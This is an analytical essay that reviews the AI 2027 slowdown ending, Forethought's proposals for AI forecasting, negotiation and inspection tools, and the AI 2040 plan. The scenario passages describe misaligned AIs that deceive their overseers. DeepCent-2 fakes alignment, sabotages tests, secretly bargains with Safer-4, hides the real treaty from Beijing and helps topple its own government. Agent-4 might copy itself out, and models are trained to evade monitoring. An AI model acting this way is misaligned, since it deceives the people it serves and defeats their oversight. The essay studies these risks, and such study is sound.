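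Safer-3's advice does not seem to have been poor. It set out the choices and their dangers clearly, though it did not openly recommend one. A president could believe all of it and still race, depending on how he values the outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that he values outright victory at 100, a deal at 70, and war or losing control of AI at zero. If he puts the chance of war at 10 per cent and ignores the risk of losing control, racing is worth 90. If he also sees a 25 per cent chance of losing control of a hastily built successor, racing is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 100, or about 68, and he should take the deal. A good advisor could therefore change his mind by getting him to take the second danger seriously. But if he valued the deal at only 60, he would still race, because of his values rather than a mistaken forecast.

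Voters can't punish the President for ignoring the advice, as Shulman hopes they would, because he does not tell them until May that superhuman AI exists. By March, most of the public wants AI development to stop. A published warning from Safer-3 about losing control might have given the President's opponents a powerful argument.

### The June summit

Both countries spend the spring converting factories to make robots. The new robot armies are small but much more advanced than human ones, and the arms race pushes each government to trust its AIs with more.

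At a summit in June 2028, Safer-4 advises some American delegates through earpieces. The Chinese delegates have special laptops connected to a new model, DeepCent-2. The diplomats observe the usual formalities, but the AIs steer the talks on both sides.

China's leaders did not trust their AIs at first. DeepCent-2 won them over by doing good work for the army and the government, and by producing a lot of convincing evidence that it was trustworthy. Although it was misaligned, it built the kind of track record that Shulman and Goldhaber hope advisors will build.

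Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats tell China this, and say they can prove it if China gives them the model's weights, the numbers that make up its neural network. Chinese leaders suspect a trick to get their best model, and refuse. The Americans then offer tests designed by Safer-4, which China could run in its own data centres. The Chinese have their older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes.

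The American diplomats suggest that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, and ask how long it has been in charge of security at those data centres. The conversation makes no progress after that. Suppose the Chinese leaders had thought DeepCent-2 equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If a test always passes aligned models and fails nine in ten misaligned ones, a pass would lower the chance of misalignment to about 9 per cent. But if DeepCent-2 can change the result, it will pass either way, and the chance is still 50 per cent. A better test wouldn't have helped unless the Chinese had computers and staff that DeepCent-2 could not reach.

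Kokotajlo and Lifland consider whether a lie detector for humans could solve this. American officials could take a test on it while swearing that DeepCent-2 was misaligned. But China would not trust a detector that American AIs had built, and DeepCent-2 might sabotage a Chinese one to make honest Americans appear to be lying. China would have needed an independent way to check before it put DeepCent-2 in charge of security.

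### The July deal

In July, DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 directly, without the Chinese leadership's knowledge. It keeps the contact deniable, perhaps by using euphemisms in public documents. It admits that it is completely misaligned and cares nothing for China. It wants to keep gathering power, computing resources and certain kinds of information forever, and it will betray the Chinese population if Safer-4 offers it enough.

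Safer-4 replies that its own alignment training worked. It says it will one day help the Americans fill the universe with "utopian colony worlds" for themselves and their allies. The two AIs then divide the resources of space according to their power, so Safer-4 gets the larger share. DeepCent-2 cares little about what happens on Earth, and will let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet in return for a few more per cent of the resources.

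Neither AI trusts the other to keep this bargain, so they need a way to enforce it. They also write a decoy treaty for people to read, which seems to give both countries almost everything they want. A new AI called Consensus-1, which the two systems design together, will enforce both treaties. Its first duty is to uphold the AIs' own agreement, and no later order or retraining can override this. The United States and China will gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1, and will inspect each other's progress.

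The two governments don't have to find every old chip. Once most of the chips in both countries run AIs bound by the treaty, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war against its own AIs. Each side upgrades its data centres in stages so that both finish at about the same time and neither can gain by backing out. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that the two countries can replace the most important chips first, so that a country that cheated would have a lot to lose from an early stage.

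Consensus-1 solves Fearon's commitment problem by working inside each country's army and economy to take away both governments' power to change their minds. Giving up that power might be worthwhile if the treaty were fair and both governments understood it, but one government does not understand it.

Safer-4 reports the whole conversation accurately to the White House, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. Both governments approve the treaty because the pace of change alarms them, the public wants a deal, and the AIs make a compelling case that the treaty is verifiable. People in both countries celebrate the news.

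Chinese officials take every step that is supposed to keep an advisor under control, hearing the terms, considering them and formally approving them, but their own negotiator has hidden the real terms from them. Two years later, pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the government's own AIs sabotage its attempts to suppress them. The protests lead to a bloodless coup, which the superintelligences on both sides had been planning for years, and then to elections. Other countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control.

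From Washington's point of view, Safer-4 has been an excellent advisor. It has told the US government the truth and got it very good terms. But its honesty does not protect Beijing, because the White House knows that DeepCent-2 is betraying the Chinese government and signs the treaty anyway. A real Chinese government that read this story would have good reason to refuse any treaty that required it to install jointly designed chips.

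The basic terms of the public treaty had been available since February, when Safer-3 offered a compromise as its third option. The United States turned them down then but accepts them in July, and better advice to the President does not explain the change. By July, an AI is negotiating for each side, and together the two can offer an enforcement mechanism that no human diplomat could. Both AIs are also superhuman at persuasion, so leaders in both capitals hear a convincing argument for the treaty. The Chinese leaders cannot tell from the argument itself that their AI is dishonest.

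The race ending also has a Consensus-1, which Kokotajlo and Lifland describe as a compromise between two misaligned AIs that serves only those AIs' interests. Humanity loses control of its own future. So the treaty mechanism can't explain why the slowdown ending is happier. The difference is that one of the two AIs that build Consensus-1 in the slowdown ending is aligned with people, because of the 6–4 vote and a training method that worked.

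### What the public's advisor leaves out

In May 2028, OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 that is still superhuman. The model has instructions to improve public feeling about AI, and according to a footnote by Kokotajlo and Lifland, nobody tells the public about these instructions. A user who asked it whether the government was handling AI well would get a skilled argument for one side.

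By 2029, most people have a superintelligent advisor on their phones. It helps them plan their lives and does its best to answer honestly, "except on certain topics." This resembles the distorted assistant Shulman worries about, but here the user did not choose the exempt topics. The advisor could be right thousands of times about careers, illnesses and law, so its users would naturally trust it on politics as well.

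People also disagree about whether to ask the latest model, called Safer-∞, what kind of society to build now that machines do almost all the work. Some want its guidance, and ask what use a superintelligence is if people won't let it advise them on their most important problems. Others fear that it could persuade humanity of any vision it liked, so asking would amount to letting it decide. The story does not resolve the argument, and in the end the government mostly leaves people to find their own way.

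The Committee's rules on shared logs and equal access for candidates keep the 2028 election mostly fair, but its members still control the AIs. The main question the scenario leaves open is whether they ever give up that control. 80,000 Hours summarizes the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

### A forecast that its authors do not recommend

According to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the main story and the race ending by repeatedly asking themselves "what would happen next", without aiming at any particular result. For the slowdown ending, they went back to the Committee's vote and looked for the most likely route from there to a future in which humans stay in control. Kokotajlo and Lifland say this took several attempts and was harder because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point.

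The authors chose the good outcome first, so the ending shows only what they think would have to go right. If they had reached it by following the story forward, it would be some evidence that good outcomes are likely. It isn't, because even the likeliest route to a good outcome could be very improbable.

Two notices in *AI 2027* make clear that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. *AI 2027* supports the Committee's decision to slow down, but does not endorse many of the other choices in either ending. It describes the slowdown as a best guess at how humanity might "muddle through" with luck, rude awakenings, hard work on alignment and decent people winning power struggles, and acknowledges that this ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. *AI 2040*, the same team's actual recommendation, allows about a decade for the alignment work that OpenBrain finishes in a few months.

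AI 2027 does not recommend the route in its slowdown ending, but includes it in the belief that many people, most notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, are aiming for something like it. It also challenges the companies to write out their own plans in similar detail. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that, judging from private conversations, they think most people at the leading companies expect no slowdown at all. They think these people have something more like the race ending in mind, and assume it will turn out well because their AIs won't be misaligned in the first place.

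Some readers think the disclaimers are not enough. In *LessDoom*, a response on his personal blog, Sergey accepts the scenario's general timing but objects to its having two endings. The worry is reasonable, because a reader who sees one disaster and one success is likely to treat the success as the plan despite the disclaimers.

### How much has to go right

The researcher Max Harms admired AI 2027 but thought the race ending was its only realistic path. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, he wrote that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles." He acknowledged that it was not meant to be realistic, but guessed that he found it even less likely than its writers did. He called it an exercise in hope, which he thought worthwhile as long as readers recognize it as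 one.

Harms doubts that OpenBrain could shut Agent-4 down so easily. Agent-4 would know that the Committee might turn against it, not least because it would have read *AI 2027*, so it would copy itself out of the company's data centres. Kokotajlo and Lifland had considered this, and think an escape would probably hurt Agent-4 more than it helped, since people might notice, and an AI that stays put and seems obedient will soon be designing its own successor. But they concede they could be wrong, and list several reasons why Agent-4 might escape. If it does, shutting down the copies at OpenBrain will no longer solve the problem.

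Harms's doubts about the Committee concern human psychology. He argues that leaders have spent their careers managing people, so they will treat a misaligned AI as a management problem and ask for better oversight rather than conclude that they need a different kind of mind. OpenBrain's chief executive proposes better oversight before the vote, and four of the ten members vote against slowing down. A real committee could easily reject the slowdown.

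Harms also worries about how OpenBrain arrives at Safer-2. He approves of keeping the model's reasoning in English and not training that reasoning to look nice. But the researchers still produce many models and keep the ones that seem safe. This favours both safe models and models that have learned to hide their plotting, and the second effect grows as the researchers reject more models for bad thoughts. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept part of this. They suspect that AIs with superhuman research skills will require stronger measures than leaving the reasoning untrained, and they expect researchers to have developed, or at least explored, such measures by 2027. Their happy ending depends on that expectation, as does the advice that Safer-3 and Safer-4 give.

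Harms also doesn't expect countries to cooperate as well as they do in the story. He thinks that if one side stops to rebuild its models, the other will overtake it, and that if both stop, some developers will take their models to other countries and start again. He thinks only a worldwide halt would be likely to work, but that it would be extremely hard to arrange and both governments would secretly cheat. In the scenario, OpenBrain stays in the race despite its pause because the President gets five rival American companies to sell it most of their computing power.

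The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), describes a tighter race, in which OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. The project wrote it because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain spends all of October training a model weaker than its September model. With rivals a month behind, that would be enough to lose the lead to a company that might still be using its own Agent-4.

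## Building forecasting and negotiation tools early

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee votes months before it has a trustworthy AI to consult. Another group of writers hopes to avoid that situation by building much more modest tools sooner, from AI systems that already exist or soon will. These tools would check whose past forecasts came true, search for a compromise among forty delegations, or confirm that a data centre is doing what its owner claims.

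The idea has two main forerunners. In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in his essay "My techno-optimism" that people should push hardest on technologies that favour defence over attack, instead of speeding up or stopping everything. He called this approach "d/acc" and included in it vaccines, secure software and tools that help people judge what is true. One of his examples was Community Notes, a feature of the social network X. Users write corrections to misleading posts, and X shows a correction only if readers who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In January 2024 the researcher Lukas Finnveden published a list of project ideas on epistemics, meaning how people and institutions come to know things. He wanted developers to improve AI's ability to find the truth ahead of its ability to persuade, and to get good systems into use.

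Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt turned this into a general programme in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, published by Forethought in March 2025. The Future of Life Foundation funded Cotton-Barratt's share of the work. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes the programme as a version of Buterin's approach limited to AI and focused on existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential.

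They sort the useful applications into three clusters. Epistemic applications help people see problems coming. They include forecasting, fact-checking and also philosophy, because a civilisation could make a catastrophic moral mistake without noticing. Coordination applications help groups reach agreements and keep them. Risk-targeted applications address a particular danger, for example by automating alignment research, screening orders for dangerous DNA, or protecting AI models from theft. The clusters overlap. Better security against theft also makes a slowdown easier to negotiate, since a country has less reason to slow down if anyone can steal the most advanced models and carry on.

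### Why a few months could matter

Forethought suggests that extra effort might bring an important application forward by a few weeks or months if many companies already want the product. If the application is less profitable or harder to imagine, the gain might be many months or even years.

A small gain could still change which of two capabilities arrives first. Suppose AI that can help design a dangerous virus arrives in month 20, and software that reliably catches orders for its DNA arrives in month 24. If the software arrived five months earlier, nobody would ever have the dangerous capability without the protection in place. The benefit depends on when misuse is likely. If the danger is the same every month, each month of exposure removed helps equally, and there is no extra benefit to having the software first. If somebody is likely to try in the first few weeks, almost all the benefit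 comes from having the software in place before the AI arrives.

Delays also do more harm when AI research is moving quickly, since a tool built on models a few months old may be far less capable than one built on the newest models. In a footnote to the paper, Forethought adds that a protective tool has to arrive early enough for people to build other systems on it. An inspection system that first works the week of a summit would be little use to the diplomats, who would have had no chance to test it or write a treaty around it.

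Charitable funding for these tools might only replace money that investors would have spent, since a bank would pay well for better forecasts and a firm planning a merger would pay for software that finds better terms. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept much of this objection in Forethought's appendices. The market may return to where it would have been without the funding, later AI may do the same work for almost nothing, and a new kind of model may make the effort obsolete, as deep learning did with earlier translation software. But they think the market could take a year or two to catch up, and that may be the period that matters. They also advise choosing applications with few paying customers.

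The objection is therefore much stronger against some tools than others. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* predicts that businesses will adopt automated negotiation well before diplomats do. It also predicts that confidential inspection will need a large upfront investment while its benefits are spread across the world, so charities and governments may have to pay for it. A fund that wanted to change the outcome would do better to spend its money on confidential inspection than on corporate forecasting, which it can leave to banks.

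### How to speed up a chosen tool

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt identify four things an AI application needs that outsiders can supply: data, scaffolding, computing power and adoption. They leave out new learning algorithms because these would usually speed up every application at once.

A system that warns officials about bad decisions could learn from a large collection of past decisions with the errors identified, but few such collections exist. Researchers mostly publish finished papers, so AI systems get the conclusions without the notes and arguments that led to them. Forethought suggests saving this unfinished work. It also wants better ways to grade performance. The Go program AlphaGo could improve by playing against itself because the rules determine who won each game. There is no equally clear rule for who did well in a treaty negotiation, so a good test would give developers something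 to train against. Ideally, training on the test would improve a model's negotiation without making it better at everything else.

Scaffolding is the software around a model that divides up a task, gives the model tools and checks its work. It can greatly improve results without new training. The next model may make it unnecessary, but Forethought thinks it could still be worth building if it helps during a critical period or produces data for later systems.

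Computing power becomes more important as AI takes over research. To move human researchers to a new subject, a company has to retrain or replace them, but it can move AI researchers by changing their instructions and reallocating chips. Whoever allocates the chips then largely decides which applications improve. Supporters of a particular tool would need to persuade these decision-makers before an intelligence explosion, because they would have very little time to listen during one.

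Some of the remaining obstacles have nothing to do with AI. A ministry may reject a good tool because it is awkward to use, because nobody has heard of its maker, or because the ministry can't risk showing it secret documents. Builders can work on all of these problems before the underlying model is good enough.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt ask people who work on existential risk to start now by finding tasks that come up often, have clear inputs and outputs, and are within reach of current systems, and by keeping good examples of the finished work for training. They say some should found companies, while others should join institutions, such as those that oversee governments, and help them automate. They also recommend planning for a time when AI makes thinking abundant. A contact-tracing app could then give each person advice based on their movements and health, and a negotiator could examine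 how every possible coalition would react to every possible deal. Some of today's work would no longer be worth doing by hand. They judge, without a calculation, that around 30 per cent of people in the field should already make this their focus and that more than half might eventually do so.

One reason to build useful tools early is that people can do it without anyone's permission. Delaying a harmful tool may require every developer to agree, since another company can fill the gap left by one that stops. Forethought adds that almost everyone welcomes getting useful tools sooner, while attempts to slow other people's work make enemies. This is a good argument for building the tools, but it applies less well to using them. A government can consult a forecasting tool on its own, but it can't use an AI arms inspector until a rival government lets it in.

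The programme could also bring dangerous AI closer. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think a negotiation app would have very little effect either way, because it might attract investment to AI but would also occupy talented people who could otherwise make models more powerful. Automated safety research is harder to judge, since methods for automating one kind of research may help automate others. They would weigh any acceleration against the benefit of having the application sooner.

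### Keeping score and preparing decisions

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) collects a series of short designs meant to help people picture such tools and start building them. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) on collective epistemics includes a way to automatically record how often anyone in public life has been right, as Shulman wants done for AI advisors.

The reliability tracker would collect a public figure's past statements and pick out factual claims, predictions and promises. An AI system would compare the claims with primary sources, the predictions with later events and the promises with what the person did. Readers would see a separate rating for each kind of statement and could open each rating to see the evidence. For example, a minister might be accurate about defence budgets but far too optimistic about when new weapons will be ready.

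The tracker has to deal with several ways of getting an undeserved score. People speak vaguely, so it would average over the plausible meanings of a statement. They delete failed predictions, so it would record deletions. They could also protect their rating by saying only what everyone already knows, so Forethought suggests also scoring how interesting their claims are. On controversial subjects, readers might choose which sources count as authoritative. That would make the tracker more acceptable, but two readers could then see different ratings for the same politician, which would bring back some of the disagreement the tracker was supposed to settle.

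Forethought reports that early prototypes of reliability trackers already exist. It estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and several hundred dollars, depending on how many claims the system checked and how carefully. A newspaper could easily afford that. It would be harder to keep readers' trust while unreliable people attacked the ratings or set up their own trackers that rated them favorably.

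Community Notes is the clearest case of a related tool already in public use. *The Making of Community Notes*, by Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, says it began as Birdwatch. By the end of 2025, X was also showing notes written by bots, which needed the same approval from human readers as any other note. Forethought takes this as proof that AI can write corrections people find useful, at least for some kinds of misleading post. A bot can respond before a false story has spread, and Forethought puts the cost at roughly 1 to 10 cents per post.

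The same sketch proposes tests for AI systems themselves. In a "flip test", the tester gives a model two versions of a question that are identical except for who benefits. For example, the tester might ask the model to judge a safety failure at its own developer, and then the same failure at a rival company. If the model consistently judges its developer more leniently, the tester has measured a bias without needing to know the correct answer to either question.

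Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) on real-time decision aids describes a "deep briefing" system for leaders who have too little time to prepare. The system would talk briefly with its user, read relevant emails and documents, and look up what happened in similar cases. Within minutes, it would produce a briefing that might take a team of analysts days to write. The briefing would set out the best options, who would oppose each, and how confident the system was about each point. The user could change an assumption and have the system redo the analysis.

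A president could ask such a system whether to impose sanctions and what would change if an ally refused to join. The system would need information about the private conversation in which the ally hinted at refusing, but much of what matters in a decision is never written down. Forethought also warns that current models do worse as situations become less standard. The president would have to trust the system with secrets and trust it not to omit an option it was biased against. In the sketch, humans stay involved in the decision, partly to catch mistakes and partly because people who hand over all their choices may gradually lose control of their future.

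A second aid, the "guardian angel", would monitor its user's messages and calendar unprompted for signs of haste, tiredness or anger, and suggest a pause before the user did something they might regret. Its simplest form would be an email plug-in that offers to hold a furious message until morning. Users would soon switch off a version that interrupted too often. Forethought also describes "fallen angels", similar tools that manipulate or restrict their users. An official using one of these tools might find it difficult to tell which kind it was.

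### Forecasts on request

Most people who want to know whether a ceasefire will hold have to rely on intuition or a commentator. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness describes a tool that would make forecasts as easy to get as a web search, and as good as those of a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of predicting events. A user might ask how good British AI will be in two years. The tool would turn this into questions whose answers can be checked later, such as whether a British company will have one of the world's ten best models by a given date. It would then look at how often similar things have happened, search for recent evidence, and report its probabilities.

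The user has to trust the choice of questions as well as the numbers. A perfectly calibrated answer about the ten best models would mislead a minister who was worried about whether British hospitals could run their own systems. Forethought notes that models often fail to recognise when a question is unlike anything they have seen, and that many of the most important questions are unfamiliar in this way.

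A scenario-planning tool would explore what might happen under different choices. The user would describe a situation and a proposed action. AI systems would then play the people and governments involved, while another AI acted as referee and decided the effects of each move. After hundreds of runs, the tool would report the most common outcomes and the points where small changes made a large difference. Human teams already combine scenario planning with crowd forecasts. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman, describes one such method, developed by the think tank RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus.

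Running the simulation many times reduces random error but not bias. If 150 of 500 runs end in war, the random error in that 30 per cent is about 2 percentage points. But if the referee always assumes that threatened governments back down, every run contains the same mistake, however many there are. Forethought worries about this sort of bias and, like Shulman, suggests testing on past events.

The third tool would do the work of an open-source intelligence analyst, who uses public information to piece together what governments and companies are doing. A reader could select a news story and get a page on who stands to gain, which explanations fit the evidence, and how likely each one is. Anyone with secret information would still have an advantage, and powerful people would have more reason to be careful about what they reveal. Forethought guesses that the public would benefit overall, but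 is not confident.

Better forecasts could also speed up a race. In the earlier example of two governments, each valued a joint halt at 60 and winning without a catastrophe at 100. Suppose both believe the 43 per cent estimate of catastrophe, so each is willing to halt if the other does. A new forecasting tool then correctly puts the chance at 20 per cent. Racing alone is now worth 80, so both governments race. With an even chance of winning, each can expect 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40, which is less than the 60 each could have had from a joint halt under the mistaken estimate.

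Forethought comes closest to addressing this when it argues that these tools are most likely to do good if many people have them, since otherwise the rich could buy the best foresight and outmanoeuvre everyone else. It says its view that the tools would help overall is a judgement call. Wide access would not solve the problem here, because both governments have the same accurate forecast and need a way to make a halt binding. A programme that sped up forecasting but left negotiation and inspection tools until later could develop helpful tools in the wrong order.

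### A negotiator for each side and a mediator between them

The simplest coordination tool in Forethought's sketches helps a group find out what it agrees on. An AI facilitator interviews 3 to 300 people in private, maps their views, and offers a proposal for them to approve or criticise, revising it until most can accept it. Forethought's examples of existing versions are the Habermas Machine, a 2024 research system that participants found valuable, and Chord, a commercial facilitation service. Forethought considers such tools fairly feasible with current models, though participants could distort the result by lying in their interviews.

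Automated negotiation is more ambitious. Each side explains its aims to its own AI delegate, which asks questions when unsure what that side would accept. The delegates talk through a neutral mediator, an AI system that can hear each side's secrets without passing them on. The mediator searches for deals that all sides would like, and each delegate returns to its side with a proposal and an explanation of why a better deal would be hard to get.

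Even a mediator that never leaks a secret can't always get the truth. In the earlier example, state A would accept no less than 50 and state B would concede as much as 70. If both told the mediator their real limits and it proposed the midpoint, they would settle on 60. But A could get 64 by claiming that its limit was 58, and B could gain by understating its own limit. If A claims 65 and B claims 55, the mediator will find no possible deal, even though any split from 50 to 70 would have suited both. Economists have proved that no mediator can entirely remove the incentive to lie without giving up some deals that would have been good for both sides. Forethought hopes for designs in which lying rarely helps, or in which it is hard to know when lying would help.

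Each government would also have to trust its own delegate to pursue the government's real interests and not present a poor deal as a triumph. Forethought calls this an unsolved problem and says that the security needed for high-stakes talks isn't possible today. It recommends practising on questions such as the temperature of an office. Success there would show that the software was convenient and could understand what people wanted, but it would be very weak evidence of how the software would perform while a foreign intelligence service was trying to break into it.

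### Inspecting a data centre in confidence

Confidential inspection could be used in a dispute like the following. Suppose two governments, A and B, have agreed not to use more than 10,000 chips to train any one AI model. A's satellites then find a new data centre in B with enough power for 50,000 chips. B says the site only runs finished models for customers, but refuses to admit A's inspectors because the building also holds military software.

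Under Forethought's design, the two governments would jointly appoint an AI auditor and agree on the question it should answer, such as whether the site has used more than 10,000 chips for a single training run since January. B would give the auditor its work schedules, electricity records and chip logs. If the logs for one week in March were missing, the auditor could ask for them, or for the cooling records from the same week. It would then send both governments a report and delete B's data.

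The report would give the auditor's answer and how satisfied it was with its access. A finding of no violation should reassure A if the records were complete, but not if B withheld a week of logs. If the auditor did report a violation, B should be able to respond with further evidence. Forethought suggests something similar in a related design for settling disputes, where the losing side can pay for a deeper review or bring in human auditors.

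A has to trust that the data centre the auditor examined is real, since B could fake one convincingly with false records. One of the first projects Forethought proposes is a system that tries to tell real environments from fake ones, so that researchers can measure how often it succeeds. B has to trust that the auditor will not retain B's secrets or hide them in the wording of the report. Both have to know that the machine is running the program they agreed on. Forethought suggests studying whether engineers could prove exactly what code is running on a computer in the same room as both parties.

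The questions can reveal secrets too, even when the auditor answers only yes or no. If A may ask whether B used more than 25,000 chips, then more than 12,500, and so on, each answer halves the range. After ten questions A would know the number to within about 50 chips. The governments would need to fix the questions before the inspection, or at least limit how many each could ask.

Accuracy that would be excellent for office work might also be dangerously low here. An auditor that checked 200 sites a month and wrongly reported a violation at 1 per cent of them would make two false accusations a month between governments that already suspected each other. Forethought considers the useful versions technically difficult for this reason. It suggests starting with lower-stakes audits, such as showing investors that a company is sound without giving them its accounts, or showing that a product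 came from ethical suppliers without naming them.

### Cartels and plotters

Companies that want to fix prices face the same difficulties as two governments that want a treaty. They have to agree on terms, and each would gain by secretly undercutting the others. A confidential auditor that could show each company was keeping its prices high would make the cartel much more stable. People plotting a coup have an even harder task, because approaching the wrong officer could get them killed. Software that secretly matched people with similar aims could introduce plotters to each other safely.

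Forethought acknowledges that the coordination tools it proposes could lead to cartels, criminal gangs and coups, so it calls for "defense-favoured" coordination technology. It still gives several reasons to build them. The benefits could be very large, and may be close to necessary for getting through the arrival of advanced AI safely. The public could use the same tools to organise against a cartel or a coup. Somebody will almost certainly build them anyway, perhaps with less care. Some versions, such as facilitation that takes place in the open, offer little to criminals.

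If others will build the tools anyway, that is a good reason to influence their design but a weak reason to make them arrive sooner. The public may also struggle to organise in response as hoped because, as Forethought itself points out, small groups with clear shared interests usually find it easier to act together than large ones do. Even if everyone got the tools on the same day, a small group of conspirators might be using them much sooner than the public.

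One way to separate the uses is to make some facts about each agreement public. Two governments can announce that an AI auditor is inspecting their data centres, and publish the questions it will answer, while keeping the data secret, but a price-fixing cartel can't announce that it exists. A service could therefore keep its clients' information confidential but publish who they are and what kind of agreement it is checking. Most treaty-makers would still find this service useful, but it would be almost useless to plotters.

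This would not settle every case. If the leading AI companies agreed to train their models more slowly, the agreement could protect the public from a reckless race or the companies from competition, and the published terms might be the same either way. Forethought proposes another tool that would help, an AI system that compares an institution's public claims with its internal records and reports contradictions without releasing the records. It mentions the British Post Office, whose faulty Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. The same check could show whether companies that said they had slowed down for safety were doing the safety work. The tool would need access that companies and ministries have good reasons to resist giving, and Forethought expects the more ambitious versions to require new laws.

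## Agreement between governments first, reliance on AI later

Forethought's tools could help governments negotiate and check an agreement, but leaders would still have to decide to seek one. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think leaders should agree to slow AI development without waiting for better advisors. On 9 July 2026 they published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which human officials arrange the slowdown and governments come to depend on AI judgement only years later. They call it "a recommendation, not a prediction" and the least bad plan they know of.

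Kokotajlo's forecasts help explain this order. In late July he told 80,000 Hours that his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, with superintelligence probably soon after. An advisor good enough to guide a president through that period might be only a few weeks old. Kokotajlo describes people taking strategic advice from systems whose design another AI invented the week before, and relying on the same systems to explain what they are doing. He thinks nobody would really control such systems or be able to work out afterwards what had gone wrong.

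Good advice might also fail to stop a race. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 war games in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In one game, the AIs at several companies told everyone who would listen that they probably couldn't align the next generation, and recommended a pause. The chief executives ordered them to go faster, because otherwise a competitor would win. People were playing the AIs, so the game is weak evidence of what real systems would recommend. But it shows why an executive might believe a warning and still ignore it, and an agreement binding every competitor would remove that reason.

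### The deal and the pause

In *AI 2040*, the world of 2027 and 2028 looks much like 2026. AI agents disrupt some professions but still need people to manage them. AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the new president has five options. Under Plan D, the companies keep racing. Under Plan C, the United States uses a few months of its lead to work on safety, and under Plan B it also sabotages Chinese AI to gain more time. Plan S halts the development of new AI. Plan A, which *AI 2040* follows, is a deal with China to continue at a slower pace. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also wrote short scenarios for the other plans. In the scenarios for Plans B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance.

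Under Plan A, the two governments locate existing chips, take joint control of the supply of new ones, and put nearly all chips in data centres open to each other's auditors. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A secret project using the remaining chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Engineers could have the monitoring technology ready in one or two years.

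Companies also have to publish how they train their models, but customers' conversations stay private. Kokotajlo calls this "total research transparency". It helps safety researchers, lets other companies catch up, and makes it much harder for a chief executive or president to make AI systems secretly loyal to them. His co-authors thought ordinary audits would probably be enough, but he did not trust the auditors.

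Computing power keeps growing during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed after several years, the race could restart with 10 or even 100 times as much. Kokotajlo therefore wants each side to be able to destroy the data centres its rival has built since the deal. The United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build in Canada, so that either country could destroy the other's without attacking its territory. The threat doesn't depend on leaders trusting an AI's opinion, and in terms of Fearon's model, it limits how far a government could shift power in its favour by cheating.

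From the early 2030s, the two governments raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate and time. Under the deal, AI matches top human experts in almost every profession in the mid-2030s, instead of by 2030. The governments then stop raising the ceiling. Companies can still make more copies of the AI, which are so cheap and fast that the economy roughly doubles every year. By 2036–37, only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs. Superintelligence arrives in 2040.

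Kokotajlo doesn't want the pause to last forever, because he expects any agreement to break down eventually. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, pointed out on Astral Codex Ten that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. But the governments can extend the pause if researchers have not solved alignment by 2040.

### When AI judgement starts to count

Kokotajlo and his co-authors give AI different work at each stage:

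| Period | What governments do | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | Let the companies race | Helps with coding and other professional work |
| 2029–30 | Agree the deal and set up inspections | Has no special part in the decision |
| Early 2030s | Raise the capability ceiling together | Does more business work at monitored sites |
| Mid-2030s to 2040 | Hold AI at the level of top human experts | Advises voters and leaders, and researches alignment |
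| 2040 | Hand over some powers, then allow superintelligence | Has the final say on matters such as nuclear launches |

The plan's four principles are to buy time, publish the research, spread AI widely and keep progress reversible; AI advice is not among them. A series of alarming incidents persuades the President to seek a deal by convincing the government that it has lost control of events. China agrees because it has similar fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

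In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Luisa Rodriguez, asked Kokotajlo what else could stop a small group from taking power. He said he wants the public to have AI advisors that forecast well and answer truthfully, so that voters are harder to fool and can tell when they are losing power. He would also ban superhumanly persuasive AI.

The advisors matter more in the mid-2030s, when governments have to decide what to do with enormous new wealth and technical ability. Alexander says the team's "excuse" for why governments have the political will to decide well is AI superforecasters and similar tools, which voters, politicians and journalists use to see which policies are likely to work and what could happen otherwise. Shulman hopes for the same effect, but in *AI 2040* governments have already stopped the race. People have years to compare the advisors' forecasts with events, and anyone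 can examine how companies trained them.

Even so, leaders would start to rely on the advisors before they could fully check them. In the scenario, companies come under pressure in 2033 to train truth-seeking AIs, but lie detectors for AI become reliable only in 2037. For about four years, a government would have to judge an advisor mainly by its record and its published training.

Most of the AIs working on safety do alignment research, and at first nobody assumes they are trustworthy. AIs from other companies watch everything they do. Testers train some models to evade this monitoring, and engineers fix the weaknesses the testers find. Kokotajlo thinks a few years of experiments could produce expert-level AIs that are honest in every situation researchers can test. This would not prove that the AIs would stay honest in new situations, but a vast number of them could work on designs that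 people could trust more.

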